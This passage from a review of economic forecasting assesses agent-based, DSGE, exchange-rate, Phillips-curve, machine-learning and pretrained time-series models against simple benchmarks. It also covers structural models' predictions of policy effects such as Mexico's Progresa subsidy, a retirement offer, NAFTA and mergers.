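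| | Original, 1 year | Extended, 1 year | Original, 3 years | Extended, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.09 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| Inflation | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Household consumption | 1.19 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| Government consumption | 1.01 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Investment | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The extended model beat the original in 33 of the 38 countries. Wiese and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare two models' marginal likelihoods. These favoured the extended model in 65% of cases, a much narrower margin than the table suggests.

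The gains in the table are suspiciously large, and part of them may come from how Wiese and colleagues measured errors. They used the typical error of a single simulation run, not the error of the average forecast. Suppose the best possible forecast typically misses by 1 point, and each run adds random shocks of the same size. A single run then typically misses by 1.41 points, while the average of many runs misses by 1. Removing the random shocks would cut the measured error by 29% without improving the average forecast.

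The comparison also can't show that adding housing or modeling households in more detail improved the forecasts, because Wiese and colleagues changed the model's features and estimated parameters at the same time. All seven estimated parameters concern firms. Forecasts from the original model with estimated parameters, and from the extended model without them, would help separate the two effects.

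Three of the seven parameters were switches for extra realism. They determined whether a firm forecasts its own growth separately from its industry's, whether it raises its price when demand for its product is strong, and whether it raises its price when its own costs rise. Wiese and colleagues turned all three off in all 38 countries because this gave the smallest errors for GDP growth over the estimation period, 1990 to early 2013. Real firms consider their costs when they set prices, so here a less realistic rule fitted the data better. Perhaps the general inflation forecast already reflects most cost increases, and firm-level estimates mainly add noise.

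### A model built from one table

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) instead simulates about 2,000 workers and estimates no parameters. Its only data are the size of the workforce, a normal unemployment rate, and one year's input-output table for 64 industries. Workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms that run out of money close. Buyers and sellers adjust prices in steps of half a percent. Once the simulated economy matches the table, it runs freely for 12 months, and the trend in its output is the growth forecast for the following year.

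For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the forecasts missed by 1.22 percentage points on average. A companion paper, *The Free-Market Algorithm* (Jaraiz, 2026), compares this with 0.91 for WIFO, an Austrian research institute described as the best professional forecaster, and 1.15 for the European Commission. The professionals probably did better than that, since the WIFO forecasts listed in the main paper imply an average miss of about 0.58 points.

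Jaraiz emphasises a much smaller error of 0.42 points, which covers only five "normal" years. Jaraiz classifies the other four, 2012 to 2015, as affected by the euro-area debt crisis and its aftermath, and the model overpredicted growth by about 2 to 2.7 points in each of them. Jaraiz says the classification is based on documented events and not on the model's errors, but acknowledges that a forecaster couldn't have made it beforehand. It also varies between countries, with 2014 and 2015 counted as normal for Sweden but crisis-affected for Austria, and every German year linked to some disturbance.

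A constant forecast of 2% growth would have missed by 0.54 points in the five normal years, slightly more than the model. Over all nine years, the constant forecast would have missed by about 0.84 points on the Statistics Austria figures that Jaraiz lists, less than the model. The model's score uses slightly different Eurostat figures, but the constant forecast is more accurate on those too.

The model was less accurate for other countries. It missed by an average of 1.27 points for Sweden and 3.68 for Germany, where it overpredicted growth every year. The average miss for France was 2.76, but this excludes two years in which the model forecast growth of 11.7% and −9.9%. Including them raises the average to about 4.5.

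A model with no estimated parameters has no estimation error, but someone still has to choose its fixed values. Firms in this model hold inventories worth two and a half months of sales, and unemployment benefits are 80% of the last wage in every country. Jaraiz (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes an earlier version that needed five or six country-specific values, including households' wealth and the share of it they spend. Jaraiz traces the excessive growth to a loop in which households buy homes, feel richer and spend more.

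The same loop does not explain why the economy recovered too quickly in the Covid simulation. With Austria's restrictions entered month by month, simulated GDP fell by 4.6% in the first year, compared with 6.6% in reality. It then grew by 13.5% in the second year, almost three times the actual rate, because new simulated firms filled the gaps in demand much faster than real ones did.

The autoregression uses no input-output table, yet it forecast Austrian GDP as well as the model by Poledna and colleagues did. This weakens Jaraiz's argument that the table must be the main source of accuracy because two very different simulations built on such tables both forecast Austria well.

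### Can free behavioural rules fit anything?

Critics have long objected that agent-based modellers can choose any rules they like, and so can reproduce almost any pattern in the data. The choice is so wide because people can fall short of optimising a given goal in countless ways, while there is roughly one way to optimise it. Poledna and colleagues call this problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality", a phrase they credit to Sims.

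They reply that detailed data leave modellers much less room for choice. They require their model to reproduce Austria's accounts in the starting quarter, have its agents use the autoregression that best fits past data, and test the model on later years. This answers part of the objection, because a modeller who takes tax rates and industries' material needs from official tables cannot adjust them to improve the fit.

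An input-output table shows how much steel a carmaker uses, but not how the carmaker forecasts sales or what it does when steel runs short. In Poledna and colleagues' model, firms plan only as much production as such shortages allow, while firms in Wiese and colleagues' model can plan more. Both models can start from the same national accounts but produce different forecasts, so the accounts cannot show which rule is right.

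Testing on later years is a stronger check, but economists developed all these models after the test years had ended and could have dropped versions that did badly. Good forecasts also do not confirm a model's rules for how households and firms behave, as Minford and colleagues showed for DSGE models using simulations. A better check would compare the rules with records of what individual firms and households do, such as how a firm changes its price after its costs rise. The forecasts need a public record made in advance, like the one the New York Fed keeps for its DSGE model. The Bank of Canada could start one, since it has adopted a version of the Austrian model alongside its main models.

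## Theory-based equations and complex methods against simple benchmarks

An agent-based or DSGE model combines so many assumptions that it is hard to tell from a bad forecast which one is wrong. A single equation taken from economic theory is easier to test. Economists have well-developed theories of exchange rates and inflation, but forecasts based on these theories have often failed to beat the no-change rule.

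### Exchange rates

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies*, forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted average of currencies. None of their models, structural or statistical, beat the no-change rule at horizons of one to twelve months. The three structural models were versions of

$$s = a_0 + a_1(m - m^*) + a_2(y - y^*) + a_3(r - r^*) + a_4(\pi^e - \pi^{e*}) + a_5(B - B^*) + u$$

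where $s$ is the logarithm of the dollar price of foreign currency, $m$ and $y$ are the logarithms of the money supply and output, $r$ is the short-term interest rate, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation and $B$ is the accumulated trade balance. Stars mark the foreign country. All three models assume that $a_1 = 1$, so if the US money supply grows 3% more than Germany's, the mark becomes 3% more expensive in dollars. They disagree about interest rates. If prices adjust at once, a higher US rate goes with a weaker dollar, because people want to hold less money. If prices adjust slowly, it goes with a stronger dollar, because it attracts foreign funds.

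Even when Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of money supplies, output and the other inputs, the models did no better than the no-change rule. The errors therefore had to come from the equations, not from forecasts of the inputs.

Estimation error may have contributed to the poor forecasts, since exchange rates had floated only since 1973. To test this, Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from theory and earlier research in a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), and estimated little beyond the intercept. The models still forecast poorly up to a year ahead across a wide range of plausible coefficients. The models also carried recent errors forward into the next forecast, much as an intercept correction does, so an outdated starting level is not a good explanation either. Meese and Rogoff could not identify a single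 main cause.

The no-change rule's lead shrank as the forecast horizon approached a year. *Was it Real?*, a follow-up, reports that the models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s.

Economists sometimes defend the theories by pointing out that traders react to news immediately. Today's exchange rate therefore already reflects what people know about future money supplies and interest rates, and nobody can predict the next piece of news. This is a good reason not to expect accurate forecasts, but it does not fully explain the result, because the actual future values of these variables contained some of that news.

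#### A retest with coefficients that can change

Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, asked whether fixed coefficients were the problem. They used seven small models to forecast monthly changes in the pound-dollar exchange rate from November 2000 to June 2017. Four came from theory, including one based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move to equalise prices between countries. The other three used the price of oil, gold or copper.

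They estimated each model with fixed coefficients, with coefficients that could drift or jump, and with coefficients that could also switch to zero, which drops the variable for a while. The table gives the range of RMSEs across the seven models, divided by the RMSE of the no-change rule:

| Coefficients | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.987–1.031 | 0.991–1.016 |
| Can change | 1.016–1.078 | 1.017–1.067 |
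| Can change or switch to zero | 0.984–0.991 | 0.969–0.990 |

Letting the coefficients change made the forecasts worse. The forecasts improved only when the method could also discard variables. Each model becomes the no-change rule when all its coefficients are zero, so the successful version probably works by staying close to that rule most of the time.

The improvement is tiny. If the pound typically moves by 2.5% in a month, cutting the RMSE by 1.5% reduces the typical miss from 2.50% to 2.46%. The forecasts for 12 months ahead predict the change in a single month a year from now, not the total change over the year.

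Few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. A joint test of all 84 comparisons (seven models at twelve horizons) was highly significant, but it treats them as independent. They all use the same exchange rate over the same 200 months, so the test overstates how sure we can be.

### Inflation and the Phillips curve

A simple forecasting version of the Phillips curve is

$$\hat{\pi}_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta_1 \pi_t + \beta_2 (u_t - u^*_t)$$

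where $u_t$ is the unemployment rate and $u^*_t$ its normal level. If $\beta_2$ is −0.3, unemployment 1 point below normal adds 0.3 points to the inflation forecast.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) reports that Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared several Phillips curves with the no-change rule in 2001 and found the rule at least as accurate over 1984 to 2000. But those years fall within the Great Moderation, a period in which Stock and Watson found little predictable movement in inflation, so the result may not apply when inflation moves a lot. Good monetary policy may also have hidden the link between unemployment and later inflation, which would fit Edge and Gürkaynak's argument.

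Agyekum and Obese tested a period that includes the surge of 2021–22. They forecast annual US consumer price inflation from 2007 onwards with real-time data, re-estimating each model every month. Their machine-learning methods used nine variables, including payrolls, GDP growth and a second measure of inflation based on the PCE price index. A random forest averages many decision trees, while gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. The RMSEs, in percentage points, were:

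| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 |
| AR | 0.83 | 1.38 | 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary regression, nine variables | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 |

Agyekum and Obese compared four machine-learning methods with the Phillips curve at horizons of three, six and twelve months. The Phillips curve was less accurate than the no-change rule at three and six months and more accurate at twelve. Gradient boosting looked far more accurate than either at the longer horizons, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only one of the twelve tests against the Phillips curve was significant at the 10% level, gradient boosting at six months, with a p-value of 0.097. Twelve tests at that level would produce about one such result by chance.

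Gradient boosting's error also grew by only 4% from the three-month to the six-month forecasts, while the other seven models' errors grew by 27% to 78%. This could happen if the training data included inflation figures from after the forecast date. Agyekum and Obese say they used only observations available at the time, but the result needs an independent check.

An oddity in Agyekum and Obese's data may also have hurt the larger models' forecasts. Revisions to annual PCE inflation have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is implausibly large for a series that usually runs at around 2%. Changes in the index's base year may have distorted the early figures. When they used revised data instead, the ordinary regression's error at twelve months fell from 2.17 to 1.78, below that of the Phillips curve. The regression's poor real-time result may therefore come from bad data rather than from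 having too many variables.

Every model underestimated the peak of 9.0% in March 2022. Three months ahead, the no-change rule missed it by 0.4 points, the Phillips curve by 0.7, gradient boosting by 1.1 and the random forest by 1.7.

### Green and Armstrong's case for simplicity

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers across many fields and firmly rejected complexity. In 81 of the comparisons, simple methods were more accurate than complex ones or about equally accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

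Those figures depend on an unusual definition of simplicity. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. Users should be able to explain how the method works, how it uses prior knowledge, how its parts fit together and how its forecasts would help them make a decision.

By this definition, a model can contain a lot of causal detail and still be simple. One model in the review forecasts US presidential elections by giving equal weight to 27 causal variables taken from nine regression models. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical regression model and 29% smaller than the best one's. Splitting a forecast into parts with different causes, as Armstrong and colleagues did with road deaths, also counts as simple. A neural network that extrapolates a single series counts as complex, even though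 it contains no economics.

The review therefore doesn't test whether realistic economic models forecast better. Some of its best results for "simplicity" came from adding causes. Only 23 of its 97 comparisons concern causal methods, and only five papers on such methods gave numbers. Their subjects include air travel, television audiences and students' grades. The review discusses no DSGE models.

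The television study also shows that some of this evidence is fragile. A regression with one variable had errors 37% smaller than those of two larger regressions, but the researchers estimated the regressions on only 34 past programmes and tested them on 12. By the $\sigma^2/T$ rule, each extra coefficient should have raised the squared error by about 3% of the noise variance, so estimation error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Much of it may be luck, because the test covered so few programmes.

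#### How they chose the papers

Green and Armstrong searched the internet by keyword, followed references and wrote to researchers, asking especially for studies in which complexity helped, a sensible precaution against bias. But they rejected most of the studies that readers suggested, because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. They also decided themselves which methods were complex, though they published their ratings. Some of the papers came from the special issue on simplicity that they were editing. They call their assessments crude and do not claim that the search was comprehensive.

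The average of 27% also overstates how much accuracy a careful forecaster would lose by using a complex method. Many of the comparisons come from the M-competitions, contests in which different methods forecast the same large set of series. Green and Armstrong compared the average error of a few simple methods in these contests with the average error of all the more complex ones, including some very bad ones. The simple methods' errors were 34% smaller in the first competition, published in 1982, and 27% smaller in the second. In the third, published in 2000, the difference was only about 1%. Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had learned to avoid the complex methods that failed badly. There is good evidence that complex methods often fail, but much weaker evidence that the best of them are less accurate than the best simple methods.

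### Complex methods that win

Complex methods did better in the next two M-competitions. The fourth, M4, covered 100,000 series, and a method based on a recurrent neural network won it, as Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar note in *MACROCAST* (2026). Such a network keeps a running summary of the past and updates it with each new observation. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined the network with exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives recent observations the most weight. His method was nearly 10% more accurate than an average of simple smoothing methods. The entries that relied purely on machine learning did poorly.

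The 2020 M5 competition used daily sales of Walmart products. The winning entry combined gradient-boosting models, and its errors were more than 20% smaller than those of the best simple benchmark. But the entrants had sales data for thousands of related products and knew future prices and holidays. Someone forecasting GDP has far fewer related series and doesn't know next year's interest rates.

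#### MACROCAST

Pretrained time-series models take this approach further. Their developers train a neural network on a vast collection of series, and forecasters then apply it to new ones, often without further estimation. These models are difficult to test because the training data may contain the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST, a network with about one million parameters, to avoid this problem. They first trained it on roughly ten million simulated series containing trends, cycles, jumps and sudden spikes. For each forecast date, they trained it further on data simulated from Bayesian VARs, autoregressions and other statistical models, all estimated using only the figures available at that date. This added training data also included rearranged blocks of those figures.

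They tested it on 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table gives the median RMSE across the series, divided by that of an autoregression that uses one past value. The factor model condenses many series into a few common influences. Chronos-2 is a pretrained model from another team.

| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
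|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the autoregression for about 86% of the series one month ahead and 75% a year ahead, but the gains were mostly very small, typically 2.9% at one month and 0.5% at a year. They were statistically significant at the 10% level for most series only in forecasts of the current month and the next.

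The gains were much larger for some individual series. MACROCAST's error for payroll employment was 25% smaller than the autoregression's at one month and 10% smaller at a year, and both gains were significant. Part of the gain reflects a weak benchmark, since the Bayesian VAR's error was also 14.5% smaller than the autoregression's at one month. For unemployment one month ahead, the Bayesian VAR was clearly better than MACROCAST. Its error was 19% smaller than the autoregression's, while MACROCAST's was only 4% smaller. For industrial production, MACROCAST and the autoregression were almost equally accurate at every horizon beyond the current month.

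Most of MACROCAST's gains over the autoregression came around recessions, especially in 2008–09. The autoregression was hard to beat in calm years, and a forecaster who judged MACROCAST only on the mid-2000s might have seen no reason to use it. The autoregression also forecast the Fed's policy rate better in 2022 and 2023, when the Fed raised the rate steadily.

#### Forecasts of New Zealand's GDP

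In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) reported much larger gains. They used three families of pretrained models to forecast annual growth in New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors one quarter ahead, from 1999 to 2024. The best family, Moirai, had typical errors less than half those of the no-change rule and an ARIMA model, a standard extension of the autoregression. Moirai's advantage over the ARIMA model was statistically significant for national GDP over the whole period.

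Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also compared a Moirai model with two models from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, on quarterly growth from 2009 to early 2019. Moirai's RMSE was 0.27 points, against 0.49 for the bank's gradient-boosting model and 0.63 for its factor model. They say these differences were not significant, but the p-values they report compare each model with the ARIMA model, not Moirai with the bank's models.

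The pandemic results give a reason to doubt all these gains. From 2020 to 2022, the largest Moirai model missed annual GDP growth by 2.5 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the no-change rule. Some of the swings were predictable, because a collapse in one quarter raises the annual growth rate a year later. But a model given only past growth cannot predict a lockdown. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the GDP series may have been in the models' training data. If so, Moirai's accuracy may partly come from memorized data. MACROCAST's smaller gains are better evidence of what pretrained models can do.

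### Learning from many series

A pretrained model can have a million parameters because its developers estimate them on millions of series, so the peculiarities of any one series matter little. If they estimated that many parameters on 300 months of one series, the rule of $\sigma^2/T$ implies that the estimation error would outweigh everything else. The parameters help detect from a series' recent past whether it is trending, returning to its average or settling at a new level, whereas those of a VAR describe relationships such as how US interest rates affect US output.

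For example, suppose a forecaster has only 20 observations of a series whose true persistence is 0.9. An estimate from those observations alone has a standard error of about 0.10. If persistence across thousands of similar series typically varies by 0.10 around a known average, the best estimate gives equal weight to that average and to the estimate from the 20 observations, and its typical error falls to about 0.07. A Bayesian VAR also pulls its coefficients towards a value, but the economist usually chooses that value rather than taking it from other series.

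This helps explain why Green and Armstrong's evidence looks so different from the M4 and M5 results. Most of the complex methods in the early competitions estimated their parameters separately for each series, so they could not reduce estimation error by pooling data across series. Smyl's method used a few smoothing parameters for each series but trained its network on many series together. The machine-learning methods of Agyekum and Obese were closer to those early methods, since they were trained only on a couple of hundred months of US data.

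An economist who adds a banking sector to a DSGE model makes more specific assumptions about how lending works. If they are wrong, the error can affect every forecast, and about 250 quarters of data may be too few to reveal it. Training a neural network on millions of series reduces its reliance on patterns that forecast badly across them. But the series have to resemble the one being forecast, because pooling series that behave differently creates bias, just as pooling countries can.

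MACROCAST still relies on some of its modellers' assumptions, because people chose the kinds of series to simulate. They supplied many possible patterns, and the network learned to recognise which one fits. Some of its training data came from Bayesian VARs and factor models, yet for the typical series it forecast better than the benchmark models of those two types. Using different patterns for different series may have helped.

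The advantage can disappear when a large model is trained on a small sample. Carriero and colleagues describe a study in which economists further trained Chronos-2, a model with 120 million parameters, on a short macroeconomic dataset. Its forecasts became worse for most variables and horizons. The economists concluded that the model had fitted the quirks of the sample and lost some of what it had learned from other series.

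## Predicting the effects of policies and conditions not yet seen

Even a network trained on millions of series has no data on the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Suppose a government wants to know how many more children would attend school if it paid their parents to send them. Regressing attendance on the subsidy can't answer this, because the subsidy has been zero in every village and every year. The sampling variance of a coefficient is about $\sigma^2/(T\,\mathrm{var}(x))$, and here $\mathrm{var}(x)$ is zero, so no amount of such data will give an estimate.

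A structural model can fill the gap by treating the new policy as a new mix of things that people already respond to. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, show how this works for a welfare benefit, and the same reasoning applies to a school subsidy. Let parents earn $y$, and let their child earn $w$ by working. With a subsidy of $b$, the family's income is

$$\text{school: } (y + b) \qquad\qquad \text{work: } y + w = (y + b) + (w - b)$$

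A family without a subsidy faces the same choice if the parents earn $y + b$ and the child could earn $w - b$. For example, if the parents earn 100, the child could earn 20 and the subsidy is 15, the family chooses between 115 with the child in school and 120 with the child at work. So does an unsubsidised family whose parents earn 115 and whose child could earn 5. An economist can therefore predict the effect of the subsidy by looking at how many families like the second one already send their children to school.

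This works only if families care about the total and not about where the money comes from. If some parents are ashamed to take government money, that can't be detected in data from before the programme. It also requires that families whose children could earn little value education about as much as other families do. Many programmes are too complicated to match this way, for example because the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. Economists then have to assume a formula for people's preferences, and the prediction depends partly on that formula.

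### A school subsidy in rural Mexico

The Mexican government tested a school subsidy called Progresa in a randomised experiment. From autumn 1998, poor families in 320 villages received payments for each child who attended school regularly, while families in another 186 villages received nothing. The programme's benefits came to about a quarter of average family income.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) estimated a model using only families who had not received the subsidy, which were those in the 186 villages and those in the other 320 before the payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another baby and whether each child will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict how families would behave if they received the subsidy. The journal version,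 *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), uses the same kind of test.

Among children aged 12 to 15 whose families were offered the subsidy, about 75% of girls and 77% of boys attended school. The 2003 predictions were within 1 percentage point of the actual rates. Such a close match involves some luck, because the comparison covers only about 220 girls and 260 boys, and sampling error alone would typically move the actual rates by nearly 3 points.

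The effect of the subsidy is harder to predict than the attendance rate, since most of these children would have gone to school anyway. For girls, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points in one comparison, and the experiment showed an increase of 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the calculation. The model predicted a similar increase for boys, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. This difference may also be due to chance. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land, and when they included families with land, the effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls.

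Two errors also seem to have partly cancelled each other out. Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted effect by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. But the model usually predicted attendance a few points too low for children without the subsidy. Subtracting those predictions instead would have given a larger effect, probably above the experimental range even for girls.

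The model failed most clearly for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. To get the subsidy, many of these children would have had to start junior secondary school late or return after dropping out, and the model may understate how hard that is.

No competing statistical model could have made the prediction, because the subsidy had never varied. After the experiment, anyone could measure the average effect by comparing villages, but only for the payments the government had chosen. Todd and Wolpin used the model to study other payment schedules. In one simulation, they ended the payments for grades 3 to 5, which nearly all children attend anyway, and raised the payments for later grades by 43%. The model predicted that this would cost the same and increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter.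 Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago reached a similar conclusion with a model that lets families respond differently to a subsidy than to a child's wages. The agreement is reassuring, but both models rely on data from the same villages, and nobody has tested the predicted effect of the new schedule against an actual outcome.

### A temporary retirement offer

A fitted equation can compete with a more realistic model when the policy changes something that already varies, such as the value of a pension. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, compared three models at a large American company that unexpectedly offered its older office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired in 1982. The researchers estimated each model on the 1980 decisions of 993 men aged 50 or over, then predicted whether the 800 who were still there would retire in 1982.

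The simplest model was a probit, a statistical equation that turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability of retiring. One of several versions used the worker's age and a rough measure of the gain from waiting to retire. Another used expected earnings, pension and Social Security benefits, and how much one more year of work would add to those benefits.

In the "option value" model, a worker estimates the value of retiring at every age up to 70, and keeps working if any later date looks better than retiring now. The third model, dynamic programming, also accounts for the worker's ability to decide later, with better information. Suppose that next year retiring and working will each be worth either 90 or 110, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each is worth 100 on average, so the option value model values next year's choice at 100. Dynamic programming values it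 at 105, because the worker will be able to pick the better option, which will be worth 110 three times out of four and 90 otherwise. This calculation is correct, but it takes far more computing, and few workers could do it.

The table shows how far each model's predictions were from actual retirements at each age. The scores are chi-squared statistics, so lower is better.

| Model | 1980 decisions (used for estimation) | 1982 offer |
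|---|---|---|
| Probit with age | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit with earnings and benefits | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal errors | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The two probits fitted the 1980 data best but predicted the response to the offer worst. One included age, which improved the fit because retirement rises steeply with age. But the offer didn't change anyone's age, so this probit predicted almost no response to it. The other, which included benefits, greatly overpredicted retirements. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this to its one-year horizon, since workers seem to consider later years too.

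The option value model was very accurate at some ages but not at others. The share of 60-year-olds who retired rose from 11% in 1981 to 42.5% in 1982, and the model predicted 42.4%. It predicted that 23% of 57-year-olds would retire, but 10.5% did. It predicted 45% for 65-year-olds, but about 90% retired. The model assumes that workers consider only money, while many real workers appear to retire at 65 whatever their pay and benefits.

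Lumsdaine and colleagues concluded that dynamic programming described behaviour no better than the simpler option value rule. Their chi-squared scores favour dynamic programming somewhat, but one offer at one company is too little evidence to confirm such a small difference. The gap between the probits and the two forward-looking models is much larger and more convincing.

Models that predicted the response to the 1982 offer about equally well gave different predictions for another policy. The researchers simulated ending Social Security's early retirement option, which lets people claim benefits from 62 instead of 65. Retirement at 62 fell by 17% in the option value model and by 15% in the dynamic programming model with normal errors. It fell by 34% in another version of the dynamic programming model, which differs mainly in the assumed distribution of random influences on workers' choices.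 That version had a score of 33.5 for its prediction of the 1982 response, similar to the others.

Leaving out the company's pension mattered even more. Estimating the normal version with Social Security benefits alone, as many researchers without pension data had to do, raised the predicted fall at 62 from 15% to 72%. Knowing what the company paid its retired workers therefore mattered much more than having a better description of how workers calculate.

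### Trade models and NAFTA

Before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico, economists predicted its effects with applied general equilibrium models. These describe production, spending and trade in many industries at once, and modellers usually calibrate them to a single year's data. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with what happened. The models drastically underestimated the growth in trade and missed much of how it differed between industries. Between 1993 and 2000, trade among the three countries grew by 57% relative to their combined GDP, and some of the predicted changes were about ten times too small.

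One likely reason is that many such models scale up existing trade. Suppose imports rise by about 5% for each 1% fall in price, and a country abolishes a 10% tariff. Imports of a product then grow by a factor of $1.1^5$, or about 1.6, so a country that used to import 100 units now imports 161. But if the country used to import none, the model predicts that it still will, even though one might expect imports to surge if the tariff had kept the product out.

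Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl used this idea to build a much simpler rule, which predicts that trade will grow most in industries where products the countries had barely traded make up a large share. The rule does not model how households or firms behave, yet it predicted the pattern across industries significantly better than the original NAFTA models did. They then used it to predict the effects of the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea.

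This result counts against those particular models but isn't evidence against detail, because the simple rule uses data on individual products, which the large models had lumped into industries. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, in *Quantitative Trade Models*, argue that the models need such data, along with a better account of how trade agreements lower the cost of trading. In a talk on NAFTA's twentieth anniversary, Kehoe (2014) still defended the approach, citing a model of Spain as proof that these models can do a good job.

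#### Separating the policy from everything else

Mexico's currency collapsed within a year of NAFTA taking effect, which made Mexican goods much cheaper abroad. A model could therefore predict the effect of the tariff cuts correctly and still be wrong about the total change in trade. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson argue in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* (2024) that comparing predicted with actual changes, as Kehoe did, confuses whether a model is right about a policy's effect with whether it predicts the total change.

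An invented example shows the problem. A country cuts tariffs in two of four industries, and a model predicts that each cut will raise trade by 10%:

| Industry | Tariff cut | Predicted effect | Actual change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes | 10% | 35% | 25 |
| Clothing | Yes | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Steel | No | 0% | 24% | 24 |
| Paper | No | 0% | 16% | 16 |

This is a terrible forecast, with an RMSE of more than 20 points. But the unexplained part averages 20 points both in industries with tariff cuts and in those without. Something else raised trade in both groups, so the model's estimate of the effect of the tariff cuts may have been exactly right.

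Adão and colleagues turn this into a test. If a model's predicted effects are correct, the difference between actual and predicted changes contains only the effects of other shocks. If those shocks are unrelated to the tariff changes $z$, then

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(z,\ \text{actual change} - \text{predicted change}\big) = 0$$

A covariance far from zero is evidence against the model. In their simulations, the ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes was a poor guide and could rise as the model's predictions about welfare got worse.

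They applied the test to a model by Fajgelbaum and co-authors of how the trade war between the United States and China affected American welfare. The data were the actual changes in tariffs, import prices, export prices and tariff revenue. The test did not reject the model's predictions for these outcomes together, but it did reject them for some of the outcomes separately. The estimated error in predicted welfare was small. The test also rejected versions of the model with different values for some key parameters, so it had some power to detect mistakes.

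A purely statistical alternative could answer only part of the question. An economist can measure the direct effect of a tariff by comparing the prices of Chinese goods with those of similar goods from elsewhere. But each tariff can also change the prices of thousands of other goods, and these effects are too numerous to estimate one by one.

The result depends on the tariffs being unrelated to other shocks. If a government raises tariffs mainly on industries that are already in trouble, the test will count the effects of that trouble as model error, or miss a real error. The simple comparison in the table would also miss any increase in trade that the tariff cuts caused equally in all four industries.

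### Predicting prices after a merger

Competition authorities have to decide whether to block a merger before anyone can see its effects, and simulations can help. Suppose firms A and B each sell a product for 10 that costs 6 to make. If A raises its price, 30% of the customers it loses switch to B. After a merger, the combined firm earns 4 on each of those customers, so losing a sale of A's product costs it $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ less than before. This works like an increase of 1.2 in A's costs. If A passes half of this on to customers, its price rises by 0.6, or 6%, before B and other rivals react. A saving of 1.2 in A's production costs would cancel the incentive to raise the price.

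The simulation therefore needs to specify how customers switch between products, how the merger changes costs, and how firms compete. Economists can estimate the first fairly well from purchase data, but they usually assume the other two, so a simulation can be wrong even if it describes customers accurately. For example, if A and B were already setting their prices together, the merger would give them no new reason to raise prices.

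Comparing the simulated price with the actual price after a merger has the same problem as with NAFTA, because costs and demand also change for unrelated reasons. The usual simpler alternative to simulation is a measure of market concentration, which can flag a worrying merger but doesn't predict a price.

Adão and colleagues point out that economists can test assumptions about competition much as they test a trade model. An assumption about how firms compete implies a profit margin, and subtracting that margin from the price gives the firm's costs. If these implied costs change when demand shifts for reasons unrelated to costs, the assumption is probably wrong.

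### Fitting a model in one setting and using it in another

Each of these cases tests one or a few models on one event. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured more systematically how well models predict in settings ("domains") they were not fitted to. In an ordinary out-of-sample test, the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it come from the same domain. Andrews and colleagues instead fitted each model to data from some domains and calculated its average error on a sample from another, which they call its transfer error.

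Some domains are harder to predict than others, so they also divide the transfer error by the smallest error that any of the methods under comparison achieves when fitted directly to the new sample:

$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{e(\rho(M), S)}{\min_{\hat\rho}\, e(\hat\rho(S), S)}$$

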